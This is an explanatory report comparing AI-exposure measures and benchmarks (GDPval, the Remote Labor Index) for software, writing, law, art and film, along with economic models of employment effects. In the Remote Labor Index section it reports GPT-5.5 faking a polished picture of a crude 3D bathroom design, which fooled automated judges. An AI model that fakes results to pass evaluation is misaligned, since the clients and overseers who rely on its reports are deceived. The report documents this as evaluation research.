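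This correction probably goes too far. Programmers may account for so much of Claude's recorded use partly because Claude is unusually useful for programming, which is part of their exposure. The correction removes that effect by treating all of the heavy use as an accident of who signed up. Yin and Ogut therefore treat the original and corrected estimates as the two ends of a range, and even that range relies on an assumption about which tasks people bring to the platform. Their rebuilt scores also rise with the number of conversations, whereas the published scores from Microsoft and Anthropic depend on whether use passes a threshold, which should make them less sensitive to a large number of heavy users.

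Another limit, which is harder to correct, is that both companies infer the user's occupation from the content of the conversation, so a marketing manager who asks Claude to write a small program is counted as doing programming work. Usage records also leave out people whom AI has displaced, so a copywriter who has lost their clients to AI and doesn't use it adds nothing to the evidence of exposure. Yin and Ogut conclude that these records are better at showing how AI helps the people who use it than how it replaces people who don't.

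In a comparison of the five fields, the gap between software and the rest is most likely to be wrong. Claude's records include a lot of programming, so they show in detail what AI does in software. A low score in another field could mean that AI is not very useful there, or that people in that field use other products.

### What the logs miss in art and film

A text assistant's usage records leave out image generators and video models, which matters most for art and film. Microsoft says it studied only chatbots.

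Copilot's records include some requests for pictures, but image generation was among the tasks it did worst in 2024. The applicability score multiplies use by completion and scope, so those poor results lower the scores of occupations that make images. The 2024 results are weak evidence of what illustrators compete with in 2026.

Anthropic's measure has an additional problem in film, because the 2023 rubric left out video. If the raters therefore classed cutting footage as unexposed, the measure excludes that task however much people use AI for it. It then covers mostly the text around a film editor's or director's job, such as scripts, schedules and emails. A usage score for these occupations therefore probably reflects their paperwork more than their craft.

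Finished-work tests avoid this problem, because testers can ask an AI for a video or a drawing as easily as for a memo.

### GDPval

The best-known finished-work test is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), named after gross domestic product. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US output. In each sector, the researchers chose the occupations whose workers earn the most in total and do at least 60 percent of their tasks digitally. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on work they had really done. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's own finished work. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

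The occupations in OpenAI's test include software developers, lawyers, editors, journalists, film and video editors, and producers and directors, but not illustrators, graphic designers or authors. The test therefore covers software, law and film fairly well, writing only in part, and art hardly at all.

Other experts in the same occupation grade a model by reading the request, comparing two unlabeled pieces of work, and saying which is better. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71 percent of the time. The grading was not perfectly blind, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

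In the 2025 paper, the experts rated work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. By February 2026 the top figure was 74 percent (60 percent wins and 14 percent ties), for GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). Patwardhan and colleagues give the same 74 percent in a 2026 update of *GDPval*. Several stronger models have come out since.

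Patwardhan and colleagues found that every model did badly in some occupations, while several came close to the professionals in others. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, an account of the 2025 results, places software developers and editors among the occupations where models matched or outpaced people. That fits the high exposure scores for software and writing. But the published grades cover only 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation, so a different result on one task can change an occupation's rate by up to 20 points. Rankings of occupations, such as lawyers against film editors, are therefore only a rough guide.

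Win rates also varied with the form of the work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 14 percent of comparisons on plain text, 46 percent on PDFs and 48 percent on slide presentations. GPT-5 won 22 percent on plain text and 36 percent on spreadsheets. The Decoder suggests that neat layout impresses graders even when the content is no better. That is plausible, but Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the occupations that hand in plain text are different from the ones that hand in slides. Either way, the low rates on plain text are a reason for caution about writing. A chatbot may halve the time an editor needs for a text and still produce a worse text than the editor would, and capability ratings count the time saved without testing the quality.

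### How much time a good model saves

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated whether using a model pays off once someone has to check its work. They imagine an expert who has the model try once, reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole job personally. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R the time to review its work, w the chance that the work is good enough and H the time the expert would need alone. On their graded tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R 109 minutes. GPT-5 finished about 90 times faster than the expert, so M was about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate was 39 percent. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, and the work goes 1.12 times as fast. Most of the ninefold-times-ten advantage disappears in reviewing and redoing.

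The same formula connects this test with the capability ratings. With these times, a model must succeed in about 28 percent of cases before it saves any time. To halve the expert's time, the standard in "GPTs are GPTs," it would have to succeed in about 78 percent, slightly more than the best score of February 2026. The formula understates the time saved in that a real expert would often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. But it overstates the overall benefit by leaving out the harm from disastrous errors. When other experts reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost, they called about 3 percent of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. A law firm would probably care more about that 3 percent than about the average time saved.

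### The Remote Labor Index

Experts devised GDPval's tasks from their own experience, whereas *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used projects that freelancers had already completed. The researchers, at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They filtered these samples and added some projects from outside Upwork, for a total of 240. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

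An AI receives the client's brief and the input files and has to deliver the whole project. Three evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. There is no partial credit, so an animation that is nine-tenths finished fails. This standard is much stricter than exposure, which only requires that AI make a task faster.

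The test included only work that evaluators could judge in a web browser, by looking or listening, so it is especially informative about art and film. Three-dimensional modeling, graphic design, architecture, video and animation are well represented. The test leaves out back-end programming, the part of software that users never see.

Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* now lists Claude Fable 5 as completing 15.8 percent of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 6.3 percent, or roughly 38, 20 and 15 of the 240 projects. The best system completed 2.5 percent when the test came out in October 2025. In July, the AI newsletter *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported a score of 16.1 percent for Fable 5. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, explains that US export controls had interrupted that evaluation after 218 projects. If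 Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6 percent, still far ahead of the others.

Part of the rise comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham say the first evaluations gave models one hour and little relevant software. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models now get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a budget of $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5), and a second AI that criticizes each draft until it approves one. The models have clearly improved too, since Claude Opus 4.5 reached only about 4 percent even after the organizers had fixed the worst of the early problems.

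The leaderboard doesn't score each type of project separately, but Scale Labs describes the early successes and failures. AI did best at sound effects, separating voices from music, logos and advertising images, written reports and gathering data. Nearly half of the failures were poor work, some of it "child-like," and more than a third were incomplete, such as videos that stopped too soon. About 15 percent had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Inconsistencies matter much more in film and animation, where a character has to look the same in every shot, than in a single logo.

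The Center for AI Safety's newer examples include a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voiceover. Fable 5's version was visibly smoother than those of earlier models and matched the sound better, but the center says a client would not have accepted it. In another project, which called for a 3D bathroom design, GPT-5.5 built a crude model and then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the result.

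An evaluator who looked only at the picture would have been fooled, and automated evaluators often were. The center built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3 percent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so scores from an AI judge are more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how much work they can do.

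### Clients, unclear briefs and long projects

In both tests, the AI gets one set of instructions and hands in its work without any exchange with a client. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require contact with other people, and GDPval leaves out communication between individuals. In practice, an illustrator normally sends a client sketches and revises them after feedback, and a lawyer may spend weeks finding out what a client wants from a settlement.

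The instructions are also unusually clear. Freelancers supplied the briefs along with their past projects, when they already knew what the client had wanted, so some of the original confusion has probably disappeared. To test the effect of vaguer instructions, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find a figure or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed.

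Another test, APEX-Agents, covers corporate law, investment banking and management consulting. As in a real office, the AI has to find what it needs among duplicate files and papers from unrelated cases. According to Brand and Burnham, the best score in February 2026 was 30 percent, even though the tasks take a person only about two hours. The test's designers revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so the score isn't a fair estimate of how much of a lawyer's work AI can do.

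The effect of project length is less clear. On GDPval, win rates were highest for tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, models did about as well on long projects as on short ones. AI still can't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as writing out the notes of a musical recording, but it finishes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. The results may differ because the tests cover different kinds of work. Few of the assignments take more than 100 hours, while a feature film or a major lawsuit takes many times that, and decisions made in the first month affect the work a year later.

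Brand and Burnham expect that even an AI with a perfect score on these tests would change jobs more than replace them. People would spend less time producing the work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results, as many programmers already do.

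## How do the scores for software, writing, law, art and film compare?

Writing and software consistently score high in studies of exposure to generative AI. Law's scores vary the most. It ranks near the bottom on one measure but has some very high scores on another. Art and film usually fall in the middle, but most of the measures leave out image and video generators, the tools that matter most in both fields.

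### Scores for twelve occupations

The table has three sets of scores. The 2023 column shows beta from "GPTs are GPTs." The next column shows the 2026 index by Mouchel and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in the version with context and calibration to Claude use. Both columns use the halving test and give half credit for added software, so the two can be compared directly. Microsoft's AI applicability score, from Tomlinson and colleagues, has its own scale and shows only how occupations rank.

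"Group" marks an average for the occupation's official category. "Group fell" means this average is lower in the MIT index than in the 2023 ratings. A dash means the researchers highlighted no figure for the occupation or its group.

| Field | Occupation | 2023 beta | MIT index, 2026 | Microsoft, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software developers | – | Group fell | 0.29 (group) |
| Software | Computer programmers | – | Group fell | 0.29 (group) |
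| Writing | Writers and authors | 0.825 | Group fell | 0.454 |
| Writing | Editors | – | Group fell | 0.367 |
| Law | Lawyers | 0.49 (group) | 0.60 (group) | 0.17 (group) |
| Law | Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.06 (group) |
| Art | Graphic designers | – | Group fell | 0.20 (group) |
| Art | Fine artists | – | Group fell | 0.20 (group) |
| Art and film | Special effects artists and animators | – | Group fell | 0.20 (group) |
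| Film | Producers and directors | – | Group fell | 0.16 (group) |
| Film | Film and video editors | – | Group fell | 0.18 (group) |
| Film | Actors | – | Group fell | 0.16 (group) |

In the 2023 column, the score for writers comes from human ratings, while the scores for the two legal entries come from GPT-4's. Two other measures don't fit the table. Anthropic highlights mainly its highest scores, led by computer programmers at 74.5 percent, according to The Decoder. The ILO's gradients, which Gmyrek charts, use the international classification of occupations, and that doesn't match the American one neatly.

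The falls in the MIT column are part of a general decline. The average over all 923 occupations dropped from 0.345 in the 2023 ratings to 0.245, mostly because the newer raters give much less credit for software that nobody has built yet. The lower averages for computing and for arts and media therefore come from stricter rating, not weaker AI. Averages rose in only two of the 22 broad occupational groups: law, and business and financial operations.

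### Writing scores high with every kind of evidence

The beta of 0.825 for writers and authors depends very little on how much credit added software gets. An occupation's shares of E1 and E2 tasks cannot add up to more than 1, so its E1 share must be at least

2 × beta − 1

The raters must have thought that a chatbot alone could halve the time for at least 65 percent of a writer's tasks, as the score weights them. For paralegals, a beta of 0.53 is consistent with a chatbot alone helping with anywhere from 6 to 53 percent of tasks. Changing what counts as added software can therefore change the score for paralegals much more than the score for writers.

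Writers and authors also score high in Tomlinson and colleagues' study of Copilot use, ranking third among 785 occupations, behind interpreters and translators (one occupation) and historians. People regularly use Copilot for activities that make up about 85 percent of a writer's job, weighted by importance. Reporters, technical writers, proofreaders and editors are all in the top 16. Media and communication workers have the highest average score, 0.38, of the study's 94 occupational groups. The group also includes public relations specialists and translators, whose scores are similarly high.

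Writing scores high, as expected, since language models produce text. Eloundou and colleagues found in 2023 that writing and programming were the skills most strongly linked to exposure. But some of writing's lead may come from the way task lists describe it. Microsoft gives the example of report writing, which O*NET lists without the interpersonal judgment, subject knowledge and ethical care that a good report takes. A rater who sees only "write reports" can easily imagine a chatbot doing it. When experts compared finished work in GDPval, models won least often on plain text.

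Writing and software also differ in how people use AI for them. Media occupations score relatively higher for what the AI does in a conversation, which suggests that people hand over whole pieces of writing. Computing occupations score high for what users are trying to do, which suggests that people get help with work they still do themselves. Tomlinson and colleagues warn against concluding that jobs in which AI does the work will disappear and jobs in which it helps will prosper.

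### Software's rank depends on whose users are counted

Computer programmers are the most exposed occupation on Anthropic's measure, with a score of 74.5 percent. The measure gives assisted tasks half weight, so a job in which people used Claude only as an assistant could score at most 50 percent. A good part of the recorded programming must therefore be automated, with Claude doing the task as part of a company's own software or with little human involvement.

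On Microsoft's measure, computer occupations rank 12th of 94 groups. Web developers score highest among software jobs, at 0.353. Software developers and computer programmers are not among the 40 highest-scoring occupations, so both score at most 0.333, well below writers.

The most likely cause is that the two products have different users. Tomlinson and colleagues note that Claude's users tend to use it for coding and mathematics, while ChatGPT's users do more writing with it. Copilot's records don't include programmers' use of AI inside code editors in 2024. Microsoft's low threshold for use reduces this effect, but it can't correct for activities that hardly anyone used Copilot for because better tools existed elsewhere.

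The scores depend as much on the choice of occupation as on the choice of product. Anthropic's average for all computer and mathematical occupations is 33 percent, less than half the figure for programmers, who are a small part of the field.

### Why the measures split on law

Scores for law differ more from study to study than scores for the other four fields. In Microsoft's scores, legal support workers, most of whom are paralegals, average 0.06, about the same as helpers in the construction trades. Lawyers, judges and related workers average 0.17. Paralegals would be expected to score higher than lawyers, since they spend more of their time on documents and less on clients and courts. The MIT index gives paralegals a score of 0.86.

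The components of Microsoft's score explain law's low figure. Coverage is the share of an occupation's work, weighted by importance, that people regularly bring to Copilot. Completion and scope measure how well the AI handled that work.

| Broad group | Coverage | Completion | Scope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
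| Legal | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Copilot finished legal requests slightly more often than computing ones, but law scores low because its coverage is half that of computing. Multiplying average coverage, completion and scope gives about 0.26 for computing and 0.12 for law, close to the published scores. If law had computing's coverage and kept its own completion and scope, the product would be about 0.24, so coverage accounts for roughly four-fifths of the gap.

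Low coverage is weak evidence about what AI could do for a law firm. The general public asks Copilot about the law, and users gave some of their best ratings to help with researching health, culture, law and policy. But few members of the public prepare case files or draft pleadings, and lawyers can do that work with products made for them. Mouchel and colleagues cite lawyers' reliance on such specialist services as an example of how records from one platform can understate use. Coverage was also rising quickly. Between January and September 2024, the number of activities that made up three-quarters of what Copilot users were trying to do rose from 20 to 28, and applicability scores also rose.

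Records of Claude's use show a similar gap. Fortune (2026) reports that AI could in theory do most tasks in legal work, but that in most sectors the use Anthropic measures is only a fraction of what AI could do.

**Credit for added software.** Paralegals' rating rose from 0.53 to 0.86 for a different reason. Tasks such as looking up a recent ruling earned half credit in 2023 because they needed added software, and many of them earn full credit under the 2026 rubric. Across all occupations, 71.5 percent of the tasks that changed class were in the added-software class in 2023. By the formula above, a score of 0.86 means the raters put at least 72 percent of a paralegal's working time in the directly exposed class.

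The calibration can't have produced this rise by favoring generous raters, because it gives 51 percent of the weight to the model with the lowest ratings overall. Even if the other models rated every paralegal task as fully exposed, this model must have given the occupation at least 0.73 for the average to reach 0.86. The figure is still a judgment about what AI could speed up, and nobody has checked it against paralegals' hours.

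The studies also weight tasks differently, which matters in a job that combines long hours of drafting with a few decisive appearances. Microsoft doubles a task's weight for each extra point of importance that workers give it on a five-point scale. The MIT index and Anthropic both weight tasks by estimated working time, and Anthropic's estimates come from Claude.

Suppose a lawyer spends 80 percent of the week drafting, which rates 4 for importance, and 20 percent in court, which rates 5. Microsoft's method weights drafting at 2⁴ = 16 and court at 2⁵ = 32. If AI helps only with drafting, it therefore covers 33 percent of the job by importance and 80 percent by time. Time is the better guide to how many hours a firm might save, while importance is more useful for judging whether the firm still needs a lawyer.

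The score for court reporters, who make the official record of hearings, fell from 0.96 in 2023 to 0.21 in 2026, while the score for paralegals rose. GPT-4's 2023 score implies that a chatbot alone could halve the time for at least 92 percent of court reporters' tasks. This seems inconsistent with the rubric, which described a text model, because the job starts with listening to people speak. GPT-4 probably based its score on producing the transcript and not on recording the hearing. The 2026 raters judged each task by its most time-consuming step, which for a court reporter is attending the hearing.

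The new score for court reporters may be too low. Speech recognition software can draft a transcript from an audio recording, and a court that accepted one would need the reporter for much less time. The official classification counts court reporters with media and communication workers, so the drop in their score doesn't affect the MIT average for legal occupations, which rose from 0.49 to 0.60.

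Lawyers also do some work in person. Anthropic names representing clients in court as a task AI still cannot do. That limits how high any measure should score lawyers, even if AI can do their drafting.

### Art's scores depend on image ability

Users often asked Copilot for pictures in 2024, and it often failed to deliver them. By coverage alone, special effects artists and animators, craft artists and graphic designers would rank in the top 3 percent of occupations, or roughly the top 24 of 785. When Tomlinson and colleagues also took completion and scope into account, these occupations fell to between the top 25 and the top 55 percent. Five of the 15 common activities with the lowest share of positive user ratings were in visual design.

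Image generators have improved since 2024, so designers and animators in 2026 plausibly fall between the two rankings, the lower of which puts them in the middle of the list.

The 2023 ratings have the same weakness in another form. Eloundou and colleagues list graphic designers among the occupations whose exposure scores varied most. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a designer has ten equally weighted tasks: two text tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up, six that need image ability, and two meetings. The designer's alpha is 0.2, beta is 0.5 and zeta is 0.8. The score is low or high depending on whether the analyst counts image generation, while a writer's alpha and zeta can differ by at most 0.35.

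Only Felten, Raj and Seamans score image generation separately. Their scores link AI applications to human abilities, such as spatial orientation, and don't compare AI's products with those of workers (Seamans 2024). Air traffic controllers also depend on spatial orientation, but they are unlikely to lose work to an image generator. A high image generation score therefore doesn't show whether AI makes what an illustrator sells.

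The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined five exposure measures to produce the ratings in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, issued in August 2026. The bureau warns that most of these measures focus on language and leave out image and video generation. The three measures of theoretical exposure also assume AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier. Both limits affect artists more than writers, because chatbots could already write well in 2023, while image tools were much weaker than they are now.

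The group averages also hide differences between occupations. Microsoft's score of 0.20 for art and design workers covers floral designers and window dressers as well as graphic designers and animators. Among the fine artists in that group, painters and sculptors do physical work that no text model can speed up, unlike digital illustrators.

### Film is spread across four groups

No exposure measure has a score for film. In Microsoft's results, film workers fall into four groups:

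- Screenwriters count as writers and authors, at 0.454.
- Special effects artists and animators are in art and design, at 0.20.
- Film editors and camera operators are with photographers and sound technicians, at 0.18.
- Producers, directors and actors are with athletes, coaches and musicians, at 0.16.

The gap between screenwriters and directors is larger than the gap between computing and law. The averages also combine very different jobs, such as film editors with camera operators and directors with sports coaches.

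Physical work lowers some of these scores. Tomlinson and colleagues had GPT-5 label each of 18,796 O*NET tasks according to whether it requires touching or moving people or objects. Two people checked a sample of 200 labels, and each agreed with more than 180. The researchers excluded the physical tasks when they calculated what AI could do itself. Typing and using a mouse don't count as physical, so the calculation includes cutting footage but not rigging a camera. Excluding physical tasks is reasonable for a chatbot, and it separates the editor's job from the camera operator's better than a group average can.

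Video generators can also affect film workers by replacing a shoot instead of speeding up the tasks in it, and none of these measures would register that. An advertiser that generates a 30-second commercial doesn't hire actors or a camera operator for it. A study that goes through the camera operator's task list will still find physical tasks that AI can't do, and will give the occupation a low score. The problem is smaller for illustrators, because people can ask a chatbot for a picture and some usage records will capture it. Low scores for actors and camera crews are therefore good evidence that AI won't do their tasks on a set, but they tell us little about whether productions will still need a set.

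O*NET splits producers and directors into several jobs, so their score also depends on how researchers combine those jobs. Tomlinson and colleagues pool the jobs' tasks instead of averaging their scores, which gives more weight to jobs with longer task lists.

### Outdated task lists affect every measure

Nearly all the measures use task lists from O*NET and so share most of its errors. Outdated lists therefore explain little of the disagreement between the measures, but they can bias them all in the same direction. The lists probably overstate how much of a software job is still writing code by hand, because software work has changed fastest. An old list distorts the scores less in law, where courts and professional rules have kept the main tasks stable.

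### Does the order of the five fields survive a change of measure?

Microsoft's ranking of 94 occupational groups covers all five fields. Media and communication workers rank 1st, computer occupations 12th, and art and design workers 32nd. The two groups that contain most film workers rank 37th and 45th. Lawyers and judges rank 40th and legal support workers 84th.

This order changes under two other measures. In Claude's records, programmers rank ahead of every other occupation, including writers. On the MIT index, law rises while both computing and arts and media fall, so law gains on the other four fields.

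Correlations across all occupations can hide large differences in how two measures rank particular jobs. With the usual half credit for added software, the MIT index and the 2023 ratings have a rank correlation of 0.92, yet court reporters were far above paralegals in the 2023 ratings and are far below them now. Most of the agreement comes from pairs such as accountants and roofers, which any measure would put in the same order. When Mouchel and colleagues gave no credit for added software, the correlation fell to 0.54, so even the broad order depends partly on that choice.

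*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (Espinal Maya, 2026) found a similar dependence. A Claude model rated how much AI could help with each O*NET task. Across 207 occupations, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the 2023 ratings when those gave full credit for added software, but only 0.21 when they gave none. Espinal Maya takes the low figure as a sign that the no-credit version measures replacement rather than help. That is doubtful, because the 2023 rubric did not distinguish the two. The figures are better evidence of how much the credit matters.

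The same paper compares 11 exposure indices. One factor, roughly how relevant AI is to thinking work, accounts for 62 percent of the variation between them. A second, which separates AI helping workers from AI replacing them, accounts for 15 percent. All five fields involve a lot of thinking work, so the first factor does little to rank them. The evidence is limited because this is a working paper by one author, and Claude's and an OpenAI model's ratings of the same 114 tasks had a correlation of only 0.41.

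To combine measures that disagree, BLS replaces an occupation's score on each measure with a percentile rank, the share of occupations that score lower. It then takes the median of the three theoretical measures and the median of the two usage measures, and uses software to sort occupations into four categories from low to very high. Percentile ranks avoid comparing levels across different scales, which would be meaningless. But the median of two numbers is their midpoint, so an occupation at the 10th percentile in Microsoft's scores and the 70th in Anthropic's gets 40, the same as one at the 40th in both. The midpoint is a fair summary for writers, whose usage measures agree, but for paralegals it could hide how much the measures disagree.

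The most secure finding is that writers and programmers rank above camera operators and actors, although much of that gap reflects how physical the work is. Whether writing or software ranks higher depends on the platform. In law, the MIT index is the better guide to what AI could do with a firm's documents, because Microsoft's low score mostly reflects legal work that the public did not bring to a free chatbot. The MIT index ranks paralegals above lawyers and places both higher than Microsoft does. The language-based measures do not support a firm ranking of illustrators, animators and film editors against the other fields.

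## Why can a highly exposed occupation keep or add jobs?

The number of jobs in an exposed occupation depends on both how much time AI saves and how much of the occupation's work people buy. If articles become cheaper to produce, publishers may commission more of them, and the extra orders may create more work for writers than the time savings remove.

### Time saved and extra demand

Suppose an article takes a writer one hour, and AI halves the time for half of the work. The article now takes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 hours, so labor per unit has fallen by 25 percent. Suppose too that the price falls by 25 percent. How many more articles people buy depends on the demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity is e, the quantity rises to 0.75^(−e) times its old level. Employment is labor per unit times quantity:

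employment = 0.75 × 0.75^(−e) = 0.75^(1 − e)

Employment falls by about 13 percent if the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and rises by about 15 percent if it is 1.5. If it is exactly 1, employment stays the same because the extra orders offset the time saved.

The example overstates AI's current effect. Halving the time a task takes, as it assumes, is a productivity gain of 100 percent, but most experiments in real workplaces find gains of 15 to 30 percent on the tasks they study, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Gains of that size on half of the work would cut labor per unit by only 7 to 12 percent, and the changes in employment would be smaller too.

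The formula also assumes that wages, working hours and quality stay the same, AI costs nothing, the price falls as much as labor per unit, and a person still works on every extra article. The table shows how employment changes when the assumptions about price and AI's role change.

| What AI does | Labor per unit | Price | Jobs at elasticity 0.5 | Jobs at elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the time for half of the work | 0.75 | 0.75 | −13% | +15% |
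| Same time saving, smaller price cut | 0.75 | 0.90 | −21% | −12% |
| Same time saving, no price cut | 0.75 | 1.00 | −25% | −25% |
| Does half of the work unaided, almost free | 0.50 | 0.50 | −29% | +41% |
| Does half of the work unaided, at nearly the worker's cost | 0.50 | 0.95 | −49% | −46% |

In the second row, the occupation's pay makes up 40 percent of the product's price. A 25 percent saving on that pay lowers the price by only 10 percent, so jobs grow only if the elasticity exceeds 2.7. Film editors are probably in this position, because their pay is a small part of what a film costs. The third row applies if a firm keeps the whole saving as profit.

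The last row is an example of what Daron Acemoglu and co-authors call "so-so automation." Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that a machine only slightly better than a worker can still be worth buying, but it lowers costs so little that demand hardly grows.

If AI can also produce the extra units without people, elastic demand protects workers much less. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which AI workers compete with people for jobs, including new ones. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at a demand elasticity of 1.5, 0.7 points at 4 and 0.3 points at 8. The exact figures depend on the simulation's setup, but the elasticity needed to avoid job losses is far above 1. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly concludes from theory that cheaper output expands an occupation only if demand is elastic and technology cannot easily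 replace the worker.

### How elastic is demand?

For the OpenAI report *The AI jobs transition framework*, Richmond (2026) had GPT-5.4 estimate each occupation's elasticity, meaning how much more of its work people would buy within two to three years if the price fell by 10 percent. The estimates put graphic designers and software developers among the most elastic occupations and editors in the middle. Richmond found almost no relationship between these estimates and exposure, so a high exposure score is little help in predicting whether demand will make up for the time saved.

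The elasticity estimates are rough. For teachers, GPT-5.4 gave 0.3 to 0.45, while a study of Wisconsin teachers found 0.72. An error of that size could turn a forecast of job losses into one of job gains for any occupation with an elasticity near 1.

Elasticity also changes as a product gets cheaper. In the early 19th century, the average adult had one set of clothes, according to a column on the economics site VoxEU. When machines made cloth cheaper, people bought so much more of it that employment in textiles grew. By the mid-20th century most people had full closets, so further price cuts brought few extra sales and employment fell. Bessen found in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* that textiles, steel and car manufacturing all added jobs during decades of rapid productivity growth. Demand for software or illustrations could likewise be elastic now and become inelastic once clients have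 all they want.

### The O-ring model: tasks that must all go well

The example above treats each task separately, so saving time on one has no effect on the quality of the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) drops that assumption. Its title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer used the seal in 1993 to illustrate production in which one bad step ruins the whole. In the paper's model, a worker's output is the quality of every task multiplied together, and spending more time on a task improves its quality.

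Suppose a lawyer divides 40 hours equally among four tasks and does each at a quality of 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. AI then takes over two tasks at the same quality. The lawyer can spend 20 hours instead of 10 on each of the others, which doubles their quality, and output rises to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. If the AI did its two tasks only half as well as the lawyer had, output would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1, the same as before, so any AI quality above half would raise output.

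Gans and Goldfarb's model predicts that pay can rise when AI automates part of a job, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. They conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks one by one, overstate displacement in such jobs. But even if each lawyer produces more, the number of lawyers still depends on demand for legal work.

The gain depends on how much the work improves with extra time. A lawyer who spends twice as long on the strategy for a major lawsuit may well do it better, but doubling the time spent on a standard lease adds very little. For routine work, the simple elasticity example is therefore probably the better guide.

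The protection also weakens as fewer tasks are left for people. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to employ someone to do them. If it is the last task, the firm saves the whole salary, so it has much more reason to invest. An occupation could look secure for years and then lose jobs quickly. Anthropic notes that, if the O-ring model is right, job losses might appear only after AI has reached every task in an occupation. Stable employment so far would then be weak evidence that an occupation is safe.

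The order of tasks also matters. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighboring steps as one chain. A firm may then give AI a step that a person does better, because that step sits between two that AI does well. They found that AI is more likely to carry out a step in practice when it also carries out the neighboring ones. Two occupations with the same exposure score can therefore differ in how much work firms hand over to AI, and in some jobs AI may take over more than the exposed tasks.

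### Average exposure and concentration

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) separates an occupation's average exposure across tasks from how concentrated that exposure is. Higher average exposure lowers demand for workers, but concentration in a few tasks raises it because, in the paper's model, workers can shift their time to the other tasks.

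Concentration is the average squared distance of each task's exposure from the mean. Take two occupations with four equally important tasks, and score each task's exposure from 0 to 1:

- In the first, every task scores 0.5. The average is 0.5 and the concentration is 0.
- In the second, two tasks score 1 and two score 0. The average is again 0.5, but the concentration is 0.25.

The model predicts that the second occupation will keep more jobs. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with two older technologies. Automatic telephone switching took over most of the work of operators, and demand for operators fell sharply. Software that files expense reports takes over one small part of an academic economist's job and leaves more time for research.

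The beta score from "GPTs are GPTs" does not show whether exposure is concentrated in some tasks or spread across all of them. An occupation scores 0.5 if a chatbot alone can speed up half of its tasks and the other half are not exposed. It also scores 0.5 if every task can be sped up, but only with added software. Lawyers' exposure is probably concentrated in their work on documents, while writers' exposure is spread across most of their tasks. The model therefore predicts better job prospects for lawyers than for writers.

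Hampole and colleagues tested the model on US firms from 2010 to 2023. They used employees' online résumés to find out which AI applications each firm had built, then matched those applications to O*NET tasks with similar wording. Firms that build a lot of AI may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers used variation partly outside the firms' control, namely whether the universities a firm usually hired from had begun to produce more AI graduates.

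A one-standard-deviation rise in average exposure cut an occupation's share of its firm's jobs by about 14.5 percent over five years. A one-standard-deviation rise in the concentration of exposure increased that share by about 7.5 percent. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset much of the remaining loss in exposed occupations.

These results support the model's two main predictions, but most of the AI in the data predates ChatGPT. The method also compares occupations with one another, so it can't show whether AI raised or lowered the total number of jobs.

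### Expert and inexpert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes. They assume that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all its remaining tasks. If a machine takes over the easier tasks, the job becomes more demanding, fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it takes over the hardest tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls.

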